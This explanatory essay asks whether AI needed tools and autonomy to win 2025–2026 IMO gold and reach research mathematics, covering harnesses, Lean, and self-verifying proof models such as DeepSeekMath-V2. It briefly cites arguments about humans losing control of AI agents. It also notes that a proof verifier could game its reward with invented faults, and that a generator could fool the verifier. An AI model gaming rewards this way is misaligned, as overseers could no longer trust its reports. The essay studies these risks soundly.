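# Did AI need tools and autonomy to reach gold-medal and research-level mathematics?

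## What an agentic affordance is, and what it would mean to need one

Mathematicians have used computers in proofs since at least 1976, when Appel and Haken proved the Four Color Theorem by having a machine check a very long list of cases. Language models, which are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word, were applied to mathematics much later. Two results, about fourteen months apart, raise the question of what such a model needs besides the ability to write.

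In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reached the gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by writing proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI's model had "no tools or internet", according to an announcement by OpenAI's Alexander Wei, quoted in Simon Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025). In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time when a smooth force acts on the fluid. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the proof came from a group of roughly 10,000 agents that could run code, read a cached copy of the internet and message each other.

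The model, the amount of computation and the kind of problem had also changed, so the comparison doesn't show that school problems need only text and that research needs tools and autonomy.

The answer matters outside mathematics because some researchers want to build powerful AI for science that does not act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes one such design, a question-answering system called Scientist AI, because humans could lose control of AI agents that have their own goals. A developer who follows this advice gives up some mathematical ability if the best mathematics depends on models that act, and little or none if it doesn't.

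### From longer reasoning to the open internet

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* uses "affordance" to mean a system's scope for action, or what it can do to the world and how freely it can do it. An agentic affordance is anything that lets a model act and see the result before it answers.

The Stanford mathematician Shurui Liu (2026) describes how language models use tools in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. A language model on its own only continues a text. The software around it, called the harness, scans that text for requests in a fixed format, such as a request for a literature search. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. So a practical way to tell affordances apart is by what they can add to the text that the model did not write.

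| What the system can do | What comes back before the final answer |
|---|---|
| Reason for longer, or make several attempts in parallel | Only the model's own text |
| Check its own work | Criticism from the same model |
| Submit work to an automatic verifier | A verdict or a score from a closed environment |
| Run code | The program's output, such as numbers or a counterexample |
| Search the literature or the web | Text that other people wrote |
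| Coordinate with other agents | Partial results and dead ends from other copies |
| Act in the open world | Responses from outside computers and people |

The top row is test-time compute, the computation a developer uses on a problem after training. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, describe Google DeepMind's version as "parallel thinking", in which the model explores several possible solutions at once and combines them before it answers. This is not yet action, because the model receives nothing from outside, however much compute it uses.

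A system can check its own work without tools. In a generate–verify loop, one model call writes a proof, another criticises it, and the system revises the proof until it passes. This loop can run without code, a proof checker, search or a network. The critic has no facts that the first call lacked, but starting fresh helps. Liu's harness shows the critic only the written proof, not the reasoning that led to it, because models, like human authors, tend to accept their own proofs.

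A proof checker gives the model a verdict that the model did not produce itself. Code and search can extend what the model can do further, though how much depends on the setting. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) distinguishes simulated environments, which have controlled boundaries and which operators can often reset, from environments where a system affects the world directly or through people. A proof checker and code in a sealed sandbox both fit the simulated kind. An agent with a cached copy of the internet can only read it, while an agent with a live connection may be able to change things on other people's machines, which is open-world access.

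Coordination is harder to classify. If ten thousand copies of one model exchange messages and none has a tool, no outside information enters, and the arrangement looks more like well-organised test-time compute than like action.

### Is it an agent?

Researchers do not agree on how far down this list a system becomes an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare seven published definitions. The 1995 textbook by Russell and Norvig counts anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it, which arguably includes a thermostat. A 2023 definition by Shavit and colleagues requires actions that serve goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) reports that people use the word even for programs that answer a single prompt. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for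 Agentic AI Systems* (2025) does not count ChatGPT on its own but does count a system that carries out a whole literature review, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include stand-alone ChatGPT-3.5 among their agentic systems. Liu follows engineers in defining an agent as a model plus a harness, and he counts chat websites as harnesses, so most readers have already used an agent by his definition.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* is more useful here because it divides agency into three properties that vary by degree: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. It claims that a system needs all three to pose the dangers the paper describes, and that removing any one would therefore address most of the risk of losing control.

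According to the paper, however, a language model usually acquires goals, in the thin sense of preferring one outcome to another, through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, played a large part in both 2025 olympiad models. By the same reasoning, an olympiad model without tools has lost most of its affordances but may have kept the other two properties. Removing its tools does not make it the non-agentic AI that the paper advocates.

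Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction and grade it in six levels, while *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) treats it as continuous and says the field has no consensus on the term. Autonomy does not necessarily increase with tool use. Nobody directs a model that writes proofs alone for four and a half hours, whereas OpenAI's staff moved their thousands of agents between problems and passed useful findings from group to group.

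### Tools in training and tools in use

A "tool-free" model works without tools when it is tested, but it may have been trained with them. A developer can train a model with a proof checker or a code interpreter, reward the attempts that pass, and then withhold these tools during the test. Liu mentions a related method, in which a harness generates worked attempts that are later used as training data.

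There is little public information on this point for the 2025 medals. Luong and Lockhart write that Google DeepMind used new reinforcement learning methods that draw on multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving data, and gave the model a curated collection of good solutions and some general hints. They do not disclose whether an automatic checker scored any of the training. OpenAI's Jerry Tworek said that its model received "very little IMO-specific work" (The Decoder, 2025). That makes heavy training on olympiad problems unlikely, but it does not establish whether the general training involved tools.

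The value of a tool-free medal as evidence depends on whether the model also trained without tools. If the developer removes tools only while the model is solving problems, the model keeps whatever it learned from them in training. Removing them from training as well might produce a weaker model, and we can't tell from the medals how much weaker.

### Contest problems and research problems

The olympiad bans tools for everyone. Under the International Mathematical Olympiad's *General Regulations* (2025), contestants work alone on two consecutive days, with three problems and four and a half hours each day. They may bring pens, rulers and compasses, but no books, calculators, computers or communication devices. Each problem earns a whole number of points up to seven, so a perfect score is 42. Only a few of the more than 600 contestants reach it each year, and sometimes none, according to the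 International Mathematical Olympiad's *What is IMO?*

A gold medal depends on a contestant's rank, so the score needed can vary from year to year. Normally no more than half of the contestants win a medal, and gold, silver and bronze are awarded in a ratio of about 1:2:3, so roughly one contestant in twelve wins gold. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reported that the gold cutoff in 2025 was 35 points. Contestants must work alone, and it is not obvious how that rule would apply to a model that explores many solutions in parallel.

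Olympiad problems are new and stay within pre-university mathematics, and contestants have about ninety minutes for each. In effect, the organisers select problems that people can solve without tools. The olympiad therefore suits a tool-free model fairly well, and a gold medal there is weaker evidence about mathematics in general than it might seem.

Liu compares contests with chess because the syllabus is fixed, every problem has a solution, and there is a large archive of old problems to train on. Research has none of these features. A research problem may be beyond existing methods, or even undecidable from the standard axioms. A technique that solved one problem often fails on the next. The work takes days for an AI agent and months or years for a person, and one wrong lemma invalidates everything that depends on it. It is hard to tell whether a partial result is progress. The published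 literature contains errors and mostly omits failed attempts.

Several of these differences make tools useful in ways they would not be at the olympiad. A quick computation can expose a false conjecture before anyone spends a week trying to prove it, and a checker can catch a wrong lemma early. A search can show that the answer already exists. Liu's example is problem 397 from the many open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It was counted among the AI successes of early 2026 until it turned out to match a problem from China's 2012 olympiad selection test.

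A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Liu argues that any task longer than this window requires some harness, meaning software around the model. That harness could carry notes forward without offering code or search, so his argument does not by itself show a need for agentic affordances.

### Four senses of "needed"

Someone who says that an AI system needed tools may mean that it could not have solved the problem without them. One tool-free success refutes this, and the 2025 medals refute it for five of that year's six olympiad problems. A tool-free failure proves much less, since a better model or a longer run might have succeeded.

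The claim may instead be that AI needed tools to succeed by a certain date. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard with AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which worked in formal languages. Luong and Lockhart recall that experts had to translate the problems first and that the computation took two to three days. A year later the company's Gemini model read the official problems and answered in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. Perhaps a plain-text model could have won a medal in 2024 with enough effort, but OpenAI's Noam Brown, whom Willison also quotes, recalled that the laboratories were still using grade-school mathematics to evaluate their models that year. So formal tools may well have been necessary in 2024 and unnecessary in 2025. A year's delay matters to a developer with rivals, even if the tool-free model eventually succeeds.

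A tool that isn't needed can still save a lot of money, because a short program can test a million cases that a model would otherwise have to write out. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes result in the "millions of dollars". OpenAI's own account gives no comparable figure for a run without code or search, so readers can't tell from it whether the tools made the proof cheaper.

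Finally, tools may be necessary for knowing that a solution is right. Olympiad graders check a few pages against a marking scheme, but a long research proof has no marking scheme and can take experts months to read. OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to reach their Navier–Stokes argument, and formalising and checking it with GPT-6 Astra, a different model, took another 17. Quanta Magazine reported that this check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Such a check can happen after the solving is over, so a model that worked without tools would still be tool-free if its finished proof went to someone else's checker.

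### What Lean checks

The checker in that case, and in most cases of this kind, is Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs in a form that a machine can verify. A Lean proof must include the steps that a journal proof leaves for a trained reader to fill in, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks every step. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes a division of labour in which AI translates the problem into Lean and explores possible proofs, while the kernel confirms the finished steps. A language model can therefore guess wildly, because the kernel rejects bad steps regardless of who or what wrote them.

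The kernel does not check that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended. The first problem of the 2025 olympiad asks about a set of distinct lines in the plane. If a translator left out the word "distinct", the kernel could accept a proof that used the same line twice and so answered a different question. People still have to read the statement and the definitions behind it. Liu reports that critics questioned whether the formal statement in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, whose Lean version runs to about 230,000 lines, faithfully captures the informal one. Lean also doesn't show whether a theorem is new or interesting, or why it is true.

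### Why the same model has to appear on both sides

Comparisons between different systems reveal little about whether a tool was needed. Google DeepMind's olympiad score rose from 28 points in 2024 to 35 in 2025, when it no longer used formal tools such as Lean. The model had also changed, so the rise doesn't show that Lean had lowered the earlier score. The Navier–Stokes proof used code and thousands of agents, which the 2025 medal-winning systems did not, but this difference is equally weak evidence that they were essential to the proof.

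A same-model comparison tests one model with and without an affordance, which removes the biggest of these confusions. Liu compares OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, working alone, with GPT-5.5 inside Rethlas, a generate–verify harness with literature search. On one algebra problem, the model alone gave a wrong proof, and Rethlas produced a correct one in 44 minutes. This is much better evidence than a comparison across years, but "alone" here means the model's web interface at its strongest setting, and Liu lists web search and code execution among the features of such interfaces. The comparison is therefore probably between a specialised harness and a general one, rather than tools and no tools.

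A fair test would have to match computation too, letting the model without tools reason for longer or make more attempts, because a harness that calls a model dozens of times uses far more computation than a single answer does. Training can also bias the result. A model trained to rely on code may do worse without a code interpreter than a model trained to work without one, so testing it could make tools look more necessary than they are.

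## The tool-free gold medals at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad

OpenAI announced its olympiad result on 19 July 2025, and Google DeepMind followed two days later. Each company's model kept to the contest's time limit and scored 35 out of 42 points, solving Problems 1 to 5 completely and scoring nothing on Problem 6. Of the 630 students who took the same exam, 67 scored 35 or more, according to *Vietnamese researcher at Google recounts 'four magical days'* (Lam, 2025), and 26 scored higher than the models, according to Scientific American.

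The companies used different graders. OpenAI hired three former olympiad medallists to mark each proof, and a score counted only when all three agreed. Google DeepMind arranged for the olympiad's own coordinators to mark Gemini's proofs by the criteria they use for students. Luong and Lockhart quote the olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, who confirmed the score and said the graders found most of the solutions easy to follow. OpenAI's proofs were harder to follow. In a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Wei called their style "a little atrocious". His colleague Noam Brown said the team had considered having ChatGPT tidy them up but decided to publish the originals.

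Both companies posted their proofs for any mathematician to check, so it matters less that OpenAI's score is unofficial. The graders can vouch for the 35 points, but no outsider checked how either model produced its proofs. Luong and Lockhart note that the olympiad's review covered the submitted answers, not the system, process or model. The claim that the models worked without tools therefore rests only on the companies' statements.

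### What each company said about tools

OpenAI almost certainly meant that the model had no tools at all. Besides Wei's "no tools or internet", Willison quotes OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck describing the model as a next-word predictor with "no tools no nothing". The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks* lists code among the things the model did not have.

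Luong and Lockhart instead wrote that Gemini "operated end-to-end in natural language", from the official problem statements to the finished proofs, to contrast it with the company's formal systems of 2024. This doesn't rule out tool use, because a model could read a problem in English, run a Python script partway through its reasoning and still write its proof in English.

In a forum thread on the announcement, *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold-medal standard at the IMO*, one commenter asked whether the model had used Lean, a search engine, a calculator or Python while thinking. Others disagreed about whether Google's wording ruled this out. The commenter later added a link to an X post from Fred Zhang's account, with the words "No tool use, no internet access". Luong and Lockhart list a Fred Zhang among the project's key contributors. In a separate post about Gemini's result, Willison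 wrote that the model had no tools or internet access and that neither company had used Lean. Lam, who interviewed Thang Luong, the leader of Google's project, also reported that the model worked without external tools.

Google answered the question through a staff member on social media, not in its official announcement. This is decent evidence, but weaker than one would like for a claim so important to the argument. A sentence in the announcement would have settled the question.

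Luong and Lockhart write that Google gave Gemini "access to" a curated collection of good solutions. They do not specify whether the model trained on the collection, received it with its instructions or could look things up in it during the exam. If Gemini could look things up, it had a small reference library, which the olympiad forbids to students and which would count as a modest agentic affordance.

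The library probably made no difference to the score. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language* includes a later statement from Vinay Ramasesh, a researcher at Google DeepMind, that a Deep Think system without olympiad problems or olympiad instructions also scores 35 points. This is close to a same-model comparison, the only one either company offered for its medal. However, his statement gave no details of the test, such as how many times the team ran it.

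The version of Deep Think that Google later sold to subscribers is a poor guide to how the medal-winning model worked. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* notes that the public model is what Google calls a "variation" of the medal-winning one, and that it can run code and search the web inside the Gemini app. Google was also open about using tools when a contest was suited to tool use. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) described how several Gemini agents had worked on problems from a university programming contest by running code and tests in terminals and then improving their solutions together.

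### How the models worked

Reinforcement learning requires a way to decide which outputs to reward. In the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which laboratories had used as a test before the olympiad, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program can compare the model's answer with the correct one, reward a match and repeat this millions of times. This method doesn't work for olympiad proofs, at least not directly, because a proof runs to several pages and two correct proofs may have nothing in common. Brown estimated that an expert needs hours to grade one.

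OpenAI's team said that it had found a way to train on such "hard-to-verify" tasks. According to Wei, early progress on these tasks persuaded the group to try for the olympiad about two months before it took place. The team never explained where the reward for this training came from. Sheryl Hsu, the third member of the core team, told Scientific American that the work included "being able to grade outputs that aren't single answers". A model may have done some of the grading during training, but that is a guess based on her remark.

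A proof checker could also have supplied the reward during training. Commenters in the forum thread suspected this of Google, which already had software for translating ordinary proofs into Lean. Google could have translated each step of Gemini's reasoning, checked it and rewarded the steps that passed. Nobody from the company confirmed this in the thread.

It isn't safe to assume that OpenAI's model trained without tools, even though it took the exam without them. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reports a remark by Jerry Tworek that the same reinforcement learning system had also produced ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs code, and a model that wrote programs in a ten-hour coding contest. This doesn't show that the olympiad model itself practised with tools.

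Both models also spent far longer on each problem than earlier ones had. Brown said that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, thought for seconds, whereas the company's new model thought for hours. Hsu said that the team had increased the thinking time towards the end of the project and that the gains surprised them. Brown also said that progress slows as problems take longer, because testing a model that thinks for 1,500 hours takes 1,500 hours.

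Google's model explored several solutions at once, and OpenAI's did something similar. Brown said on the podcast, when asked about multi-agent systems, that the team had scaled up "parallel compute" and that "there's a multi-agent component to that". He declined to describe the techniques, except to say that they were general and that OpenAI had used them, or planned to use them, in other systems. He did not say how many copies of the model ran, whether they read each other's work or how the system chose which proof to submit.

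Without tools, such an arrangement is still only test-time compute, but it weakens the comparison with students. The mathematician Terence Tao made this point in July 2025 by imagining a human contest in which a team leader lets all six students work on a problem together and submits only the best solution, or quietly withdraws the team if none is good enough. Students who might not even win bronze under the normal rules could then reliably win gold. Tao said he would not comment on self-reported scores from companies that had not disclosed their methods before the contest.

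The time limit restricts elapsed time but not the amount of computation, so it doesn't resolve this objection. A thousand copies of a model running in parallel for four and a half hours add up to about six months of running time.

### What the companies kept back

Neither company published how much computation it used, whether measured in money, hardware or number of attempts. Luong told Lam that shortly before the olympiad his team at Google wanted a new configuration that needed much more computing power than was available. He persuaded three other large teams and senior leaders, including Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to let him have the extra computing power. He also said that the training data included worked solutions from contests around the world, that about 30 former medallists had helped, and that the volume of data was "vast" but confidential.

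OpenAI disclosed less. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the company, asked what each problem had cost, how the model differed from its predecessors and whether it had trained on raw or prepared text. The Decoder reported that OpenAI did not disclose these details.

| | OpenAI's experimental model | Gemini Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of reasoning | Yes | Yes |
| Parallel attempts | Yes, with a multi-agent part that OpenAI did not describe | Yes |
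| Code, web search or Lean during the exam | No, in OpenAI's own announcement | No, according to a member of staff |
| Collection of solved problems | No olympiad-specific material, according to a researcher | Yes, form of access unclear |
| Tools during training | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Amount of computation | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Outside check of the set-up | None | None |

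### What 35 points can establish

If the companies' accounts are accurate, a language model could score 35 points on the 2025 exam without using agentic tools while it worked. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* supports this. It reports that SU-01, a later and much smaller model, scored 21 points on the same exam directly and 35 with extra computation at test time.

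The gold medals clearly required more than the ability to work without tools. When the testing project MathArena gave the 2025 problems to the public models then available, the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, earned 13 points, even though the testers selected from 32 attempts. The gold-medal systems scored 22 points more through some mix of better training and more computation, but the companies disclosed too little about either for outsiders to tell how much each contributed.

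The medals are much weaker evidence about whether tools would have helped, because neither company published a run of the same model with a code interpreter or a proof checker. OpenAI's reasons for avoiding Lean had little to do with how useful it is for olympiad problems. Brown explained that the organisers had invited the company to a Lean version of the olympiad about two months before the contest, and that it declined because it was working on general reasoning in ordinary language. Wei added that people can approach far more of the world through informal reasoning than they can formalise. When the podcast's host suggested that informal reasoning had now caught up with formal verification, Brown replied, "I would not say that's the right takeaway." He thought a general model combined with a formal system could be better than the general model alone.

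Both models also scored exactly 35, the cutoff for gold, so one lost point on any of the five problems they solved would have meant silver. Wei said that some sets of problems would favor the models and others would favor students, and that the 2025 paper fell somewhere in the middle. If another hard combinatorics problem had replaced a geometry problem, the same models might well have missed gold. Six problems are a small sample, and neither company reported how often its model would succeed if it took the paper again.

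### Problem 6

Problem 6 was the only problem on the exam that reasoning in text did not solve, even with a great deal of computation. The task is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. The tiles can be any size, but their sides must lie on grid lines and they cannot overlap.

The obvious plan, leaving the diagonal uncovered, takes 4048 tiles, 2024 for the staircase-shaped region on each side. Nothing beats this plan on grids of two or three rows, but a grid of four rows can be done with five tiles instead of the plan's six. The uncovered squares are then the second in the first row, the fourth in the second row, the first in the third row and the third in the fourth row. A two-by-two tile fits in the middle, with four one-by-two tiles around it like the blades of a pinwheel.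 Larger patterns built on the same idea bring the total for 2025 rows down to 2112.

A solver must also prove that no arrangement uses fewer tiles, which takes a second idea. Listing the column of each uncovered square, row by row from the top, gives the numbers from 1 to 2025 in some order. Let *a* be the length of the longest increasing sequence that can be picked from this list without reordering it, and *b* the length of the longest decreasing one. A theorem that Paul Erdős and George Szekeres published in 1935 implies that *a* × *b* is at least 2025, so *a* + *b* is at least 90. One known solution shows that the number of tiles is always at least 2025 + *a* + *b* − 3, and therefore at least 2112.

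Students found it about as hard as the models did. According to Willison, six of the 630 contestants solved it fully and another 55 earned at least one point, so 569 scored zero.

Hsu said that OpenAI's model returned "No answer" instead of guessing, after the team had put a lot of computation into the problem. The team was pleased, because earlier models tended to produce a confident false proof when they were stuck, and mathematicians had complained to Brown about this. Wei said the model failed because current models are good at problems made of many small steps, whereas combinatorics often requires a leap. He doubted that he could have solved the problem himself, even with months to think and a big hint.

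Running code is the kind of help most likely to have made a difference on the first half of the problem, finding the right number. A short program could check all 24 ways to choose the uncovered squares on a grid of four rows, find the arrangement with five tiles, and so refute the obvious guess. Slightly larger grids would begin to show the pattern. Researchers later tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for programs, on this half of the problem. Such experiments would not have proved that 2112 is the minimum, though a proof is easier to look for once the right number is known.

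A proof checker looks less useful for Problem 6. It could have rejected a false proof that 4048 is the best possible, but OpenAI's model submitted no false proof. The model lacked an idea, which a checker can't supply. The formal provers that attempted the same exam with Lean also missed Problem 6.

None of this shows that tools were necessary for Problem 6, which six teenagers solved with pen and paper. SU-01 also scored zero on it despite its extra computation, but SU-01 is a small model, and a better one might find the pinwheel by working through small grids in text.

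### The 2026 olympiad

A year later, at the olympiad in Shanghai, two Chinese companies claimed perfect scores. Xiaohongshu, the company behind the social network RedNote, said that its model dots-note-3.0 had solved all six problems. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported this as the first perfect score of 42 by an AI model. Huawei claimed the same score for its assistant Celia (Xiaoyi in Chinese). Only seven of the 666 students earned a perfect score.

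The grading seems to have been official in both cases. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reports that the olympiad's organisers evaluated both sets of solutions. According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, technology companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to submit their solutions within a set time. Xiaohongshu said the rules forbade any human intervention. These conditions are tighter than anything OpenAI announced in 2025, but they restrict human involvement and do not ban software.

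Xiaohongshu's system did use tools. van Weelie (2026), in *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview*, relays an account from the company's AI laboratory, dots studio, which built a harness around a branch of its model. The harness generated proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them, so its generate–verify loop didn't rely only on the model's own criticism. The account doesn't name the tools. They might have included a code interpreter or Lean, which can run in a sealed environment, or a search engine, which usually can't. The model that dots studio released publicly in August was not the system that earned the 42, and the technical report it had promised within a week had not appeared by 17 August.

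Less is known about Celia. *Huawei's Xiaoyi AI Assistant Wins Gold at IMO 2026 with Perfect Score*, a short summary on a minor website, describes an agent system built on Huawei's openPangu 2.0 Pro model and reports progress in "tool collaboration". If the summary is right, Celia wasn't tool-free either, though the phrase could cover anything from a calculator to a proof checker.

These scores don't show whether tools added the missing seven points, because both the models and the problems had changed and neither company published a score for its model without the harness.

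Jurnalul also reports four more perfect scores on the 2026 paper, for systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. These came from a private test by Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, who used agents based on Claude to grade the proofs. Anthropic makes Claude, so its system was graded by agents based on its own model. The four scores deserve much less weight than the two official claims until human graders have read the proofs.

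*deepseek wins imo gold on 12 cents* (2026), by the coding-agent company Cline, tests more directly whether models need tools. Cline gave public models the 2026 problems without internet access or any tool except one for submitting a solution. It claims that a DeepSeek model earned a gold medal for 12 cents. Another public model, GLM 5.2, scored 21 points, five more than the median student. Cline counted the best of several attempts, which favors the models because a contestant has to choose which proof to submit without knowing the marks. Even so, the result suggests that by 2026 a model could come near a gold medal without code or search and at very little cost. It doesn't show whether a model under the same restrictions could have scored 42.

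## Public models that check and revise their own proofs

Outsiders could not test the claim that the two gold-medal models worked without tools, because neither model was public. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) reported the same result with models available to the public. Huang and Yang's program ran a generate–verify loop with web search, code and all other tools switched off. It solved Problems 1 to 5 of the 2025 olympiad, but not Problem 6, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and later with Grok 4 and GPT-5. They published the code, prompts and finished proofs.

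### What the models scored without the loop

The baseline comes from the MathArena test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 13 points. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) report in *MathArena* that a later model, GPT-5, averaged 16.0 points and Grok 4 averaged 5.0. Human judges marked the proofs, and a bronze medal required 19 points.

The models had already done some self-criticism to get these scores. Each model wrote 32 proofs per problem, judged them against each other in a knockout tournament and submitted the winner. One human judge read some raw drafts and estimated that without this selection, scores would have been below 10%, or about four points.

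Huang and Yang cite a baseline of 21.4%, or nine points, for Grok 4, which is higher than the figure from Balunovic and colleagues. Both are far below the gold cutoff.

Some of the failed proofs were close to correct, and a second reading might well repair them. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* quotes MathArena's view that models could improve significantly "if these relatively minor logical issues are addressed". But the loop apparently did more than fill small gaps, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 scored zero on Problem 2 in every run without the loop and both solved it with the loop.

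### Draft, criticise, revise

The loop begins with a prompt for a rigorous proof, or for partial results if the model can't find one. Huang and Yang found that these first drafts were mostly poor. One reason is that Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words) for reasoning in one answer, and it nearly always used them all. The program therefore has the model review and improve its draft, with another 32,768 tokens available for reasoning.

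Next, the same model receives the problem and the proof, with instructions to act as an olympiad grader. It must check every step without repairing anything. It sorts the faults it finds into critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, where a step's conclusion may be true but the reasoning is incomplete. When it finds a gap, it assumes the step's conclusion is true and continues, so that one report can cover the whole proof.

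An optional step then reviews the report and deletes false alarms. The model revises its proof to address the remaining criticisms. If it disagrees with a criticism, the prompt encourages it to rewrite the passage more clearly. The revised proof goes back to the grader.

The program accepts a proof only after it passes five checks, and ends the attempt if serious faults keep appearing. Huang and Yang ran the procedure several times on each problem because a single run could fail.

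### How strong the result is

In the first versions of the experiment, Gemini's prompts included hints to try induction on Problem 1 and analytic geometry on Problem 2. Huang and Yang later removed both hints, changed nothing else and still obtained proofs, though this took more computation. They argue that the hints only narrowed the search. That seems right for these two problems, although choosing a method is part of solving an olympiad problem.

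The published proofs are the main evidence that the five solutions are correct, and Huang and Yang don't report any official grading. They report a score of about 85.7%, which would be 36 of 42 points, but five complete solutions are worth 35. GPT-5 came out after the olympiad, so its training data could have included the solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 came out before the olympiad, so this is less of a concern for their results.

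The 2025 International Mathematics Competition, a contest for university students, provided a better test. It took place after Huang and Yang had released their code. MathArena ran the code with Gemini 2.5 Pro and had its own graders mark the proofs. Huang and Yang report that the model scored 94.5% with the loop, enough for third place among 434 human participants, and 57.7% without it, enough for 92nd.

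This comparison uses the same model throughout but doesn't control for the amount of computation. Huang and Yang write that they ran their procedure "some number of times", so readers can't tell how much of the olympiad gain came from criticism and how much from extra attempts. This hardly matters for the question of tools, since neither criticism nor extra attempts bring in anything from outside the model.

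The loop failed on Problem 6 with all three models. Gemini found the obvious arrangement with 4048 tiles and then tried to prove that no arrangement uses fewer. Its proof assumed that each tile lies on the same side of the uncovered square in every row it spans. The two-by-two tile at the centre of the pinwheel pattern violates this assumption, because it lies to the left of the uncovered square in one row and to the right of it in the next.

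### A model trained to grade itself

Huang and Yang changed only the models' instructions. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to check and revise its own proofs, and released it publicly. They had noticed that when a model wrote and assessed a proof in the same answer, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate checker easily found flaws.

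They first trained that checker, which they call a verifier. They collected 17,503 problems from a website for competition mathematics, had an earlier model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to mark a sample. A complete proof scored 1, a proof with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof 0. The verifier learned to list a proof's faults and predict its mark, and it received more reward the closer its prediction was to the expert's mark.

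A verifier could still earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right low mark while listing faults that did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed faults were real and justified the mark. After they included its judgement in the reward, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the meta-verifier itself.

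Finally, they trained a generator to write a proof followed by an assessment of it. If the answer follows the required format, the reward is

*R* = 0.76 × *P* + 0.24 × *A* × *Q*

where *P* is the verifier's mark for the proof, *A* measures how close the generator's own mark comes to that mark, and *Q* is the quality of its self-assessment. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. A worthless proof that the generator calls perfect earns 0, but the same proof earns 0.24 if the generator admits the failure and describes the faults accurately. Honesty therefore pays, provided that the verifier can see the flaw. A wrong proof that fools the verifier can earn as much as a correct one.

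As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find. Shao and colleagues therefore ran the verifier many times on each new proof and used the meta-verifier to confirm the faults it found. They then used the resulting marks to train a better verifier. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human marking entirely.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* shows one way to reward proofs in training without a formal proof checker. The verifier started from a model already trained on mathematics and code. The paper doesn't describe that earlier training in detail, so it doesn't show that a model can reach this level without tools at any stage of its training.

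### DeepSeekMath-V2's results

For the hardest problems, the model started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 criticisms of each, 4,096 in all. It then paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight criticisms and wrote 512 revisions. It repeated this process until a proof passed all 64 of its checks, or for at most 16 rounds. Shao and colleagues describe no code interpreter, search engine or proof checker in this procedure.

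The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad, again missing Problem 6. It scored 73.8% on the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, also a gold-medal result. On the 2024 Putnam, the leading contest for undergraduates in North America, it scored 118 out of 120, and the best human score was 90. Mathematical experts marked these proofs. However, all three exams had been public for months before the model's release, so it may have seen some of the problems or solutions.

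*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper from the MathArena project, reports a test that avoids this problem. The organisers of the 2025 Putnam supplied the questions at the time of the contest. MathArena gave them to a related model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which used the same search procedure. The official graders knew that an AI had written the solutions but not which one. The model scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human participants.

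### Why repeated checks can mislead

Both systems depend on the idea that a proof is probably correct if it passes many checks. Suppose 30% of a model's drafts are correct, and its checker accepts 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 drafts, the checker accepts 27 of the 30 correct proofs and 7 of the 70 wrong ones, so about 79% of the accepted proofs (27 of 34) are correct.

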